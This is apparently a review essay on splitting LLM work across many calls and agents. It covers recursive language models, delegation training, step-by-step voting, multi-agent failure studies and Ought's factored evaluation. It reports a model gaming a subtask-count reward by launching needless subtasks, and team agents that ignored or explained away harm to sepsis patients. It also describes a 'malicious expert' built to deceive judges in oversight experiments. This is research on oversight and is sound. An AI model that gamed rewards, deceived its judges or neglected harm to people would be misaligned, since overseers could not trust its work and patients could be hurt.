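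In the OOLONG benchmark, for example, each test item includes a long list of short questions, and the model might have to determine whether more of them are about entities or abbreviations, which requires classifying nearly every question by its meaning. An RLM can write a loop that sends each question to a smaller model to classify, then count the results in Python. The loop can make thousands of these requests with a few lines of code, whereas an agent that delegates by writing out every request in words could make only a few.

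Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tested a version that could write code but couldn't call other models. The scores below are for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding answers across 1,000 documents) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA (questions about a code repository) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
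| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (the same, but comparing pairs of entries) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The documents in BrowseComp-Plus are far too long for GPT-5's context, so GPT-5 alone scores zero. Nearly all the gain there comes from searching the text with code. Sub-calls matter more on the OOLONG tasks, where keywords don't reliably indicate what each line means. On OOLONG, the average cost per question rose from 14 cents for GPT-5 alone to 43 cents for the full system.

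Later work casts doubt on how much the sub-calls help. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) repeated three of these comparisons with GPT-5. Sub-calls added only 2.5 points on OOLONG and lowered the scores on BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA by 3.7 and 5.7 points. The two teams' OOLONG results differ mainly because the version without sub-calls scored 50.5 in the Apple team's test and 36.0 in the earlier one. The test had only 50 questions, so some of this difference may be chance. The Apple team got a larger gain by having the model write eight programs for each question. They kept the programs that agreed on the most common answer and chose among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised the OOLONG score of the system with sub-calls from 53.0 to 65.5.

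Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two open models on 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2 scored 87% on OOLONG when it read the text directly and 60% as an RLM. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% when it read the text directly and 42% as an RLM, but the 0% was misleading because the model had found the answers and the scoring program rejected them for being inside long explanations.

Wang also found that a second layer of sub-calls made both models worse on OOLONG. In the original experiments, though, GPT-5 improved with depth on OOLONG-Pairs, from 58.0 with one layer to 76.0 with three. The open model Qwen3-Coder generally got worse with depth. It made more syntax errors than GPT-5, and when its sub-calls could also write code, they could make the same errors.

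Even a strong model can choose a bad split. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many steps that depend on each other. The model solved 39% of them alone and 51% as an RLM, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 6%. With hints in the prompt about how to decompose the problems, it solved 32% of the mathematics problems and 66% overall.

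### Training a model to delegate

Few models have had much training in dividing up work. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave several models only two tools, one for reading part of a document and one for handing a subtask to a fresh copy of the model. GPT-5.4 and two open models delegated only occasionally, and sometimes gave a copy the entire original question. Claude Opus 4.6 created so many copies that it used up $300 on a test of 100 questions, and it still got the counts wrong.

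Sandlund then trained a small open model on examples of good splits. Each copy of the model had only 8,000 tokens of context. On 30 OOLONG questions per document length, the trained model scored about as well as GPT-5.4 reading the whole text at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but worse at 160,000.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead, in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. Their agent works in Python and can call a function that starts another copy of itself on a subtask. Copies can start further copies, so the agents form a tree. For each training task, the model produces eight separate trees. Every agent in every tree then receives a reward:

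$$R(X)=s(X)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(X_i)$$

Here *X* is the agent's own task, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the subtasks it gave to other agents, and *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent solved a task. The number λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4, an agent that solves its task and delegates three subtasks, two of which succeed, gets 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. An agent that doesn't delegate gets no bonus.

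The algorithm compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the top agents in the other seven trees. Training makes the agent's actions more likely if its reward was above that average and less likely if it was below. There are usually many more agents at the bottom of a tree than at the top, so the algorithm gives each layer equal total weight.

The bonus depends on the share of subtasks that succeed. When the researchers tried rewarding the number instead, the model learned to launch many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. In two of the three main experiments, they set λ to 0 because the model already delegated enough without a bonus.

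Scoring each subtask separately also helped. In a crafting game called TextCraft-Synth, where a program can check whether each agent made what it was asked for, this method reached 89% success, compared with 79% when every agent received the top agent's reward. The other two experiments had no exact check on subtasks, so GPT-5-mini scored the subtasks.

Gandhi and colleagues compared these recursive agents with single agents trained on the same tasks. The token counts in this table are averages over tasks where both kinds of agent had some success:

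| Benchmark | Score, single | Score, recursive | Tokens, single | Tokens, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1,029,000 | 196,000 |
| OOLONG-Real (long game transcripts) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 15,100 | 324,800 |
| DeepDive (web research) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 19,900 | 561,400 |

In the crafting game, the recursive agents scored higher than a single agent while using a fifth of the tokens. The single agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. But most of this rereading takes little compute, because the system can cache text it has already processed, and the recursive agents wrote twice as much new text. The gap in scores was largest on the hardest items, where the recursive agents succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%, even though its context was large enough for every task.

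On the other two benchmarks, the recursive agents used more than 20 times as many tokens as the single agent. To test whether extra attempts would help the single agent as much, the researchers gave it up to 25 tries at each task and counted only the best one. This favors the single agent, since in practice nobody knows which try is best. The single agent still reached only 48% on the hardest crafting tasks. On the game transcripts, it scored 0.29, below the recursive agents' 0.32, and took about three times as many steps.

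That is good evidence that delegation did something repeated sampling couldn't. But the researchers made this comparison on only two benchmarks, and not on DeepDive, where the difference in tokens was largest. The models were also small. On the transcripts, the single agent had trained with a context too short for the documents and had learned to rely on keyword searches. A model that could read the whole text might have been a stronger baseline. On an easy task, finding one relevant email, the single agent caught up by the end of training.

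### When does splitting beat one long call?

Decomposition can help because each model call has a shorter input, because ordinary code does part of the work, or because the system uses more computation. Many experiments change all three at once.

Anchan and Sen (2026) model the benefit of shorter contexts in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. Suppose that a task has *L* steps and that a step fails with probability ε(*c*) when the context is *c* tokens long. Let *g*(*c*) = −log(1 − ε(*c*)), so that the risks from different steps can be added together. At step *t*, a single agent has a context of length *c*ₜ. If the work passes from agent to agent, with a short summary each time, the context at that step is only *c*′ₜ. But each handoff carries a risk *h* that the summary leaves out something important. With *H* handoffs, splitting wins when

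$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\bigl[g(c_t)-g(c'_t)\bigr]>H\,h$$

In their example, agents check a ledger one transaction at a time. With their illustrative numbers, a single agent has a 92% chance of checking six transactions without an error, and a chain of agents, each handling up to five transactions, has a 91% chance. For 20 transactions, the single agent has a 57% chance and the chain has a 71% chance. For 100, the chain has a 16% chance and the single agent has almost none.

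Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on a real model. They measured how its errors increased as its context grew and how much it lost in handoffs, and predicted that splitting would do better from about 10 steps. Splitting did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't observe the crossover.

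Tran and Kiela argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) that splitting would have no such advantage if a model used long contexts perfectly. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so passing summaries between agents can only lose information. Across three model families, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts when both used the same number of thinking tokens. Teams beat single agents when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the context, which fits Anchan and Sen's explanation.

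Gowda (2026) studied what happens when exact code replaces part of a model's work, in *Decompose, Don't Expand*. The setting was an editor for 3D scenes. If a user asks to make all the wheels red, the system has to find the wheels, choose the right operation and extract the value "red". At first, each of nine models did all of this alone. Gowda then had ordinary code find the objects and choose the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and split up requests for several edits. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and one of the strongest was Claude Fable 5.1:

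| Subtask | Smallest model, before | After | Fable 5.1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Extracting values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Requests for several edits | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled object | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

Gowda emphasises that the models became nearly equal on the subtasks that the code took over. All nine models scored 86% at choosing the operation, and eight scored 91% at finding the objects. Models have to score alike when the code gives them the answer before they see the question, whether or not that answer is right. For Fable 5.1, the code was worse at choosing operations than the model had been. Across all 88 test items, the smallest model went from 24 correct answers to 75, while Fable 5.1 went from 78 to 79.

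Naming an unlabelled object from its description didn't split into parts that code could handle. The larger models generally kept their advantage on this subtask, though the test included only nine examples of it. The subtask also limits the whole approach, because code can look up the wheels only if someone has already labelled them. Using code here therefore makes an otherwise unusable system work when the model is small, but with a strong model the benefits are mostly cost and predictability.

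The remaining factor is extra computation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested ensembling, which takes the most common of five answers to each question. Ensembling raised accuracy by 5.98 points on average, compared with 0.94 for decomposition. It used slightly more model calls, 4.85 per question instead of 4.04.

Much of the gain from voting came from giving the model more chances to finish. On 51% of the questions in one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used its whole 16,000-token budget without giving an answer, and voting gave it five attempts. Qwen3.6-plus never ran out of tokens. For that model, voting gained 2.5 points on average across four benchmarks and decomposition lost about 0.4. The questions fitted easily in one context, and no code took over any of the work, so decomposition added little except more calls. For questions like these, it is better to make one long call and use any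 spare budget to repeat it.

Extra calls can remain useful for much longer when a program can check each piece of the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes software along with machine-checked proofs that the software is correct. When GPT-5 agents divided a proof into subgoals, adding calls to the same attempt was better than starting a second attempt until the total reached about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls. A likely reason is that a proved subgoal stays proved, so later calls can build on it even if the call that proved it is unreliable.

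## What does it take to make many calls work together reliably?

When a program can check every piece of work, as it can with proved subgoals, later calls don't build on mistakes. Most work has no such check, so even a low error rate makes long chains of calls unreliable. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

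### Voting on each step

The simplest remedy is to make each call several times and take a majority vote. With three independent calls per step, the majority is wrong only if at least two calls are wrong, which happens about three times in 10,000. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly then rises from 37% to 97%. But the orchestrator has to take the vote at every step. If it ran the whole chain three times and voted only on the final answers, at least two of the three runs would be right just 30% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

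For much longer chains, a fixed number of votes is wasteful, because most steps are easy and a few need more votes. A better rule is to keep calling until one answer leads by *k* votes. Suppose there are only two possible answers. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k* has a mirror image, with every vote swapped, that ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*. The sequence that ends well has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, and its mirror image has *k* more wrong ones, so the good ending is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

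$$P(\text{step right})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For a million steps at *p* = 0.99, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a given step fails | Chance that all million steps succeed | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Almost zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one call per step and makes each step 99 times less likely to fail. If the orchestrator instead stopped as soon as any answer had four votes, it would make almost the same number of calls but complete the whole task correctly only 71% of the time, because it wouldn't collect more votes when the first few disagreed.

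All these figures assume that errors are independent across calls. If the model gets the same 1% of steps wrong every time, voting doesn't correct those errors, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right stays at 37% however many votes there are. If half of its errors recur in this way and half are independent, the chance with a majority vote of three is 60% instead of 97%.

A single step that the model usually gets wrong can make a very long chain likely to fail. Suppose the model gets one of the million steps right only 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but at *k* = 4 the chance of success falls from 99% to 16%. Extra votes lower the chance further, to below 2% at *k* = 10, because they make the more common answer, which is wrong at this step, more likely to win.

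### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In an earlier test, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

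Meyerson and colleagues had each call make a single move. The call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and only these two carried over to the next call.

They chose the model by estimating costs in advance. The right move at every position was known, so they could test several models on a random sample of steps and calculate how many votes each would need. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest mistakes, but the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was much cheaper overall. About 1 in 1,000 of its short replies was wrong. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle with a two-vote lead and 99.9% with the three-vote lead they used.

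Before counting the votes in the full run, the orchestrator also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and made a new call instead. At first, a program had repaired badly formatted answers, but the reasoning in those replies had often gone wrong before the answer. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten.

Discarding badly formatted or long replies hardly changed the average error rate, because there were so few of them, but it made errors less correlated. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong much more often when the researchers repaired bad formatting and allowed long replies.

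The system made every move correctly. Three rounds of voting settled nearly all the steps, though one took 18. Before the full run, the researchers had tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. That was encouraging, but the test covered only 1% of the puzzle and could easily have missed a step like the one that took 18 rounds.

Small steps were essential to keeping the cost down. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if every move in them matches, and long replies usually contain a mistake. In the paper's cost model, at *p* = 0.99, having each call make 100 moves would roughly double the cost of a million-move job, and having each call make 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

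The main limit on the result is that every prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could think of one, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Like Ought's Turing machine argument, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the workers could have found the program they ran.

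The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. The strategy allows one right move at each position, a program can compare two answers exactly, and one line of text contains everything the next call needs. Two good paragraphs of a report would never match word for word, so Yang and colleagues describe a method for such cases in which a model picks the answer most consistent with the others. This still assumes that common answers tend to be right, which fails when many answers make the same mistake.

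Meyerson and colleagues suggest reducing shared mistakes by rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. They also tried letting agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, another task with a known procedure.

### Engineering decisions

In most projects, the designer has to make choices that are automatic in the Towers of Hanoi. One is what text to include in each call. Too much brings back the problems of a long context, but too little leaves the purpose of the subtask unclear. In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent at first gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.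 Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

The output format has to suit the way the orchestrator will combine the results. To train a model to delegate, Sandlund used questions such as how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. If each call reads one piece of the document and returns only the number of such sections it found, neither call sees enough of a section split across two pieces to judge it. The calls should instead return the number of sentences with a proper noun and the number without one for each section, so that the calls above them can add up each count before comparing the totals.

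Sentences can also run across the boundary between two pieces. Sandlund had each call handle every item that starts in its piece and read 200 extra tokens at a time until the last item was complete, so no item was lost or counted twice.

A correct reply is useless if the program can't read it. *MASLab* (2025) examined failures in AgentVerse, a method that begins by having a model list the members of a team in a fixed format. With a small open model, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. A designer can reduce these errors by asking for simple formats, or by using software that only lets the model produce valid ones. The Towers of Hanoi result is a reason for caution, because a malformed answer can be a useful sign that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

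Another choice is whether calls run in parallel or in sequence. Sandlund's model learned to do both. To count things in a long document, each call splits its text in half and passes the halves to new calls that run in parallel, until the pieces are short enough to read. For 64 pieces, this takes six rounds of splitting. When a task depends on order, such as tracking a variable whose value keeps changing, each call reads one piece, updates a running record and passes it to the next call, so 64 pieces take 64 calls, one after another.

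Errors in combining results grew with the length of the document in both arrangements. The trained model scored 100% on finding specific facts at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. But its score fell from 100% to 64% on tracking variables and from 100% to 18% on finding the most common words, because calls discarded information that the calls above them needed. For example, a word can be common across a whole document without being common in any one piece. These scores come from only five questions per task at each length. The model had also trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so some of the decline may come from unfamiliar lengths.

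Parallel calls can also delay each other. Anthropic's lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search delayed the whole system, and the lead agent couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone off course. Letting agents work without waiting would fix both problems, but would make it harder to combine results and to keep agents from acting on outdated information.

*Caching*, or storing work for reuse, saves money in two ways. A model provider can store the processed beginning of a prompt, so later calls that begin with the same text cost less. This is a reason to put shared instructions first and the details of the subtask last. An orchestrator can also store whole replies and reuse them when the same request comes up, for example after a crash. But it has to turn off this reuse when it collects votes, because if the second and third votes on each step are copies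 of the first, the chance of getting through 100 steps is back to 37%.

Retries are safest when something other than the content of the answer shows that a call failed, such as a timeout or an unreadable reply. If the orchestrator retries whenever an answer looks surprising, it may keep retrying until it gets an unsurprising answer. For long runs, Anthropic combines automatic retries with checkpoints, so a run can resume from where it failed. It also found that agents adapt surprisingly well if the system tells them a tool isn't working.

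The orchestrator also needs a rule for when to stop. Anthropic's early agents sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or continued after they had enough information. So Anthropic put rough budgets in the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

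Anthropic's research system used so many more tokens than a chat that Anthropic recommends such systems only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. It also found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did. Meyerson and colleagues instead chose a cheap model and paid for more votes, which made sense because each step was so easy.

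Finally, engineers have to be able to find out what went wrong. Anthropic's users complained that agents missed obvious information, and its engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded every step. Rerunning the system often doesn't help, because agents make different decisions even with identical prompts. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that wrong runs often finish without any error message and that models asked to identify the cause of a failure can disagree.

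A useful log records exactly what each call received and returned, and which calls supplied its inputs. To trace a wrong answer, a person starts with the final call and checks its inputs. If an input is wrong, they go to the call that produced it and check its inputs too. If the inputs are right and the output is wrong, they have found the mistake. If they checked the orchestrator's answer that a frog has one hundredth of a cell, the volumes of the frog and the cell would both look reasonable, so the mistake must be in the division.

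### When do teams of agents help?

This kind of tracing has also shown which failures are common. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 types, using 1,642 recorded runs in the latest version. The most common failure was repeating finished steps (about 16%). Others included agents taking actions that didn't match their own reasoning (13%) and not recognising when to stop (12%).

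Many systems had a verifier, but it often checked only superficial things, such as whether code compiled. Cemri and colleagues tried to improve ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles in a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesigned workflow with stronger verification raised it by 15.6. The researchers concluded that fixing many of the failures would require deeper changes.

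The systems in that study used older models, but later work has found some of the same problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. In another example, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the one correct minority view disappeared.

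Other failures depend on how the system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure types (repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations) didn't arise in these systems, but the separation produced new types.

Sorting failures into types doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used nine models, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest, and gave the single agent and the teams the same total budget of steps. In an *independent* team, the agents don't communicate, and the system joins their results at the end. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator that directs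 the other agents, a *decentralised* team discusses until it reaches agreement, and a *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct discussion between agents.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
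| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The finance questions split naturally, because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied a company's operations. The Minecraft tasks had no such natural division. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up budget that the team needed for thinking.

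Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their own results include exceptions. On the office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, a decentralised team still did 6% better. On the command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34%, a centralised team did 19% worse. The statistical model behind the rule explains about 37% of the variation in held-out scores, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. The two software benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little. The rule is a reasonable basis for trying a single agent first, but it matters more whether the task can be divided into parts.

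They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. The poor results of independent teams aren't evidence against voting, because the system joined their answers together without comparing them.

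The number of agents also matters. In tests of building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight. Beyond that, coordination took up more of the work. Tokens per agent is a measure of compute use, not quality, and the total number of tokens rose with every agent added.

### When nobody checks the whole

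A team can get a bad result even if every agent does its own part well. Ought worried about this in its human experiments, where nobody saw the whole tree. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens with AI agents and tested ways to prevent it.

In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both, so they had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if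 the program discharged everyone else.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. With the other two models, the difference was 5 points or less.

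The researchers attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A coder who worked on one module often never ran the complete program on real data, so it didn't see which patients the program would send home. When agents in teams did notice the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. They ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Staying within an assigned task is often good behavior, and the researchers point out that agents that freely changed each other's work could also cause harm.

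To test this explanation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of every run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. In a regression that controlled for those three behaviors, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

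This is good evidence, but Sonnet 4.6 had access to each run's outcome when it labelled the agents' behavior, so it may have been more likely to find neglect in runs that went badly. The researchers tried to limit this bias by requiring a direct quotation for every label.

The researchers tried several obvious remedies that didn't reliably work: a group chat, reviewers for each module, reviewers told to test the whole system for safety, and instructions telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. They got the best results by making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety requirements document. With both in place, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task.

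The two measures seem to work differently. Teams with a safety lead tested the program and found problems more often. The document on its own didn't change how often agents tested anything, but it modestly improved the results, probably because it made each coder more cautious about its own module.

The other main task was to build a program that recommends news articles. The articles with the most views were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but the pattern across models was different. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a model will work safely in teams on another. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less here, since the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

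The researchers found a similar gap when Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead closed the gap. All the models in the study were Anthropic's, and both software tasks came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so other groups still need to test whether the finding holds more widely.

Voting wouldn't have solved the problem on the sepsis task. Even if each coder had written its module several times and kept the most common version, nobody would have counted the patients the finished program sent home. The safety lead could count them because the program was small enough for one agent to run and understand, which may not be true of larger projects.

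## How can a judge evaluate work too large to read?

The safety lead on the sepsis task could run the whole program and count the patients it sent home. Nobody can check a very large project that way, or an answer based on a book the judge hasn't read. Ought designed factored evaluation for these cases. The judge chooses between answers by asking smaller questions about them, and other people who know as little as the judge settle disagreements over the answers to those questions.

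Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will save more money and time than it takes. The person can't tell who is right, and the experts may care only about being chosen. But if two experts disagree about which factors people mention in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, anyone can check by reading the posts. With reliable answers about the posts and about a recent clinical trial, the person could judge answers to a harder question, such as which factors to consider, and that would help them decide whether to have the surgery.

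### A game with two experts

Ought tested this with a game. A judge gets a question about a text they haven't read, along with answers from two experts who have read it. One expert tries to be accurate and honest. The other tries to get the judge to accept an answer that sounds plausible but anyone who had read the text would reject. The judge doesn't know which expert is which, and can ask them subquestions before choosing.

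If the experts disagree about a subquestion, a different judge chooses between their answers in the same way, asking further subquestions if necessary. A branch ends when a judge can choose without asking any.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gave an example in a 2019 talk. The text was a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. Slightly simplified, the game goes like this:

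1. The top judge has to decide whether the project could have worked. One expert says that it had fundamental problems. The other says that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.
2. The judge asks for arguments and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. One expert says it is strong, and the other says that there are claims that refute it.
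3. A second judge has to settle that disagreement, and asks whether the programme's makers doubted that the material would work at full size.
4. A third judge compares two quotations from the article. One says that the material was bulletproof. The other says that the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier this way.

None of the judges has read the article, but the third can easily see that the second quotation answers the question. The second judge then knows that the boat is weak evidence, and the top judge can discount it.

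For the honest answer to win at the top, the judges at the bottom have to recognise it from the text in front of them, and each judge higher up has to ask subquestions whose honest answers are enough to make the right choice. If both conditions hold, the judges one level above the bottom receive only honest answers, so they choose correctly, and so does every judge above them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) formally defines the second condition as the requirement that a procedure for combining subanswers return the correct answer whenever all of them are correct.

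The questions must also get easier at lower levels, or the game never ends. The honest expert must be able to answer whatever the judges ask, which later research on debate found isn't guaranteed. The malicious expert has an easier job, because one false subanswer can be enough if it changes the decision above it and that decision changes the next one up.

Checking everything takes a lot of work because these trees grow as quickly as Ought's recursive recipes do. If each question has six subquestions, a two-level tree has 36 questions at the bottom and a four-level tree has 1,296.

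### Music reviews, 650 characters at a time

In 2019, Ought ran the game on album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A typical question was what the reviewer thought of the album. Each judge could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, and ask up to six questions. Nobody could lie about what a quotation said or where it appeared in the review, so judges could trust that quotations were accurate, but the malicious expert could still choose a misleading one.

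Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the participants' strategies worked only for these rules or for music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies intensively, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. One idea was to split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence for each claim. Another was to always ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, then follow it. None of the strategies seemed sufficient alone.

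Trees also grew too large to finish. The tree that occupied 22 people for more than two months had 42 subquestions. Two levels of subquestions are enough to reach that size, since six subquestions with six more under each make 42. The 195 assignments average more than four per question.

Mistakes were another problem, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text. If each judge chose correctly 95% of the time, all 43 decisions in a tree of this size would be right only 11% of the time. Ought therefore decided it needed ensembling. But voting works less well here than in the Towers of Hanoi, because the malicious expert looks for answers that fool people, and an answer that fools one judge is likely to fool the others.

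Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch to get trees to finish. The experts agree on one path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This is close to debate. In an interview with Filan (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes said debate is much easier to organise than a tree, because a tree with 30 questions needs 30 people if nobody is allowed to know the whole context, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

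Ought acknowledged it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on these short reviews. It decided to design the strategies itself and test them on much smaller trees.

### Judging one step of an argument

William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues at Ought published the result, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. Each judge now assessed one step of an argument that an expert had written out in full beforehand, and no longer asked questions.

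The expert first read a film review and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the review.

Each claim had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, the expert divided the argument into subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Both groups also saw rebuttals.

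At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. Ought used a *weakest-link* rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

Ought made 51 trees about 51 reviews and collected 2,722 judgements in total. It had enough judgements to analyse 49 of the trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps.

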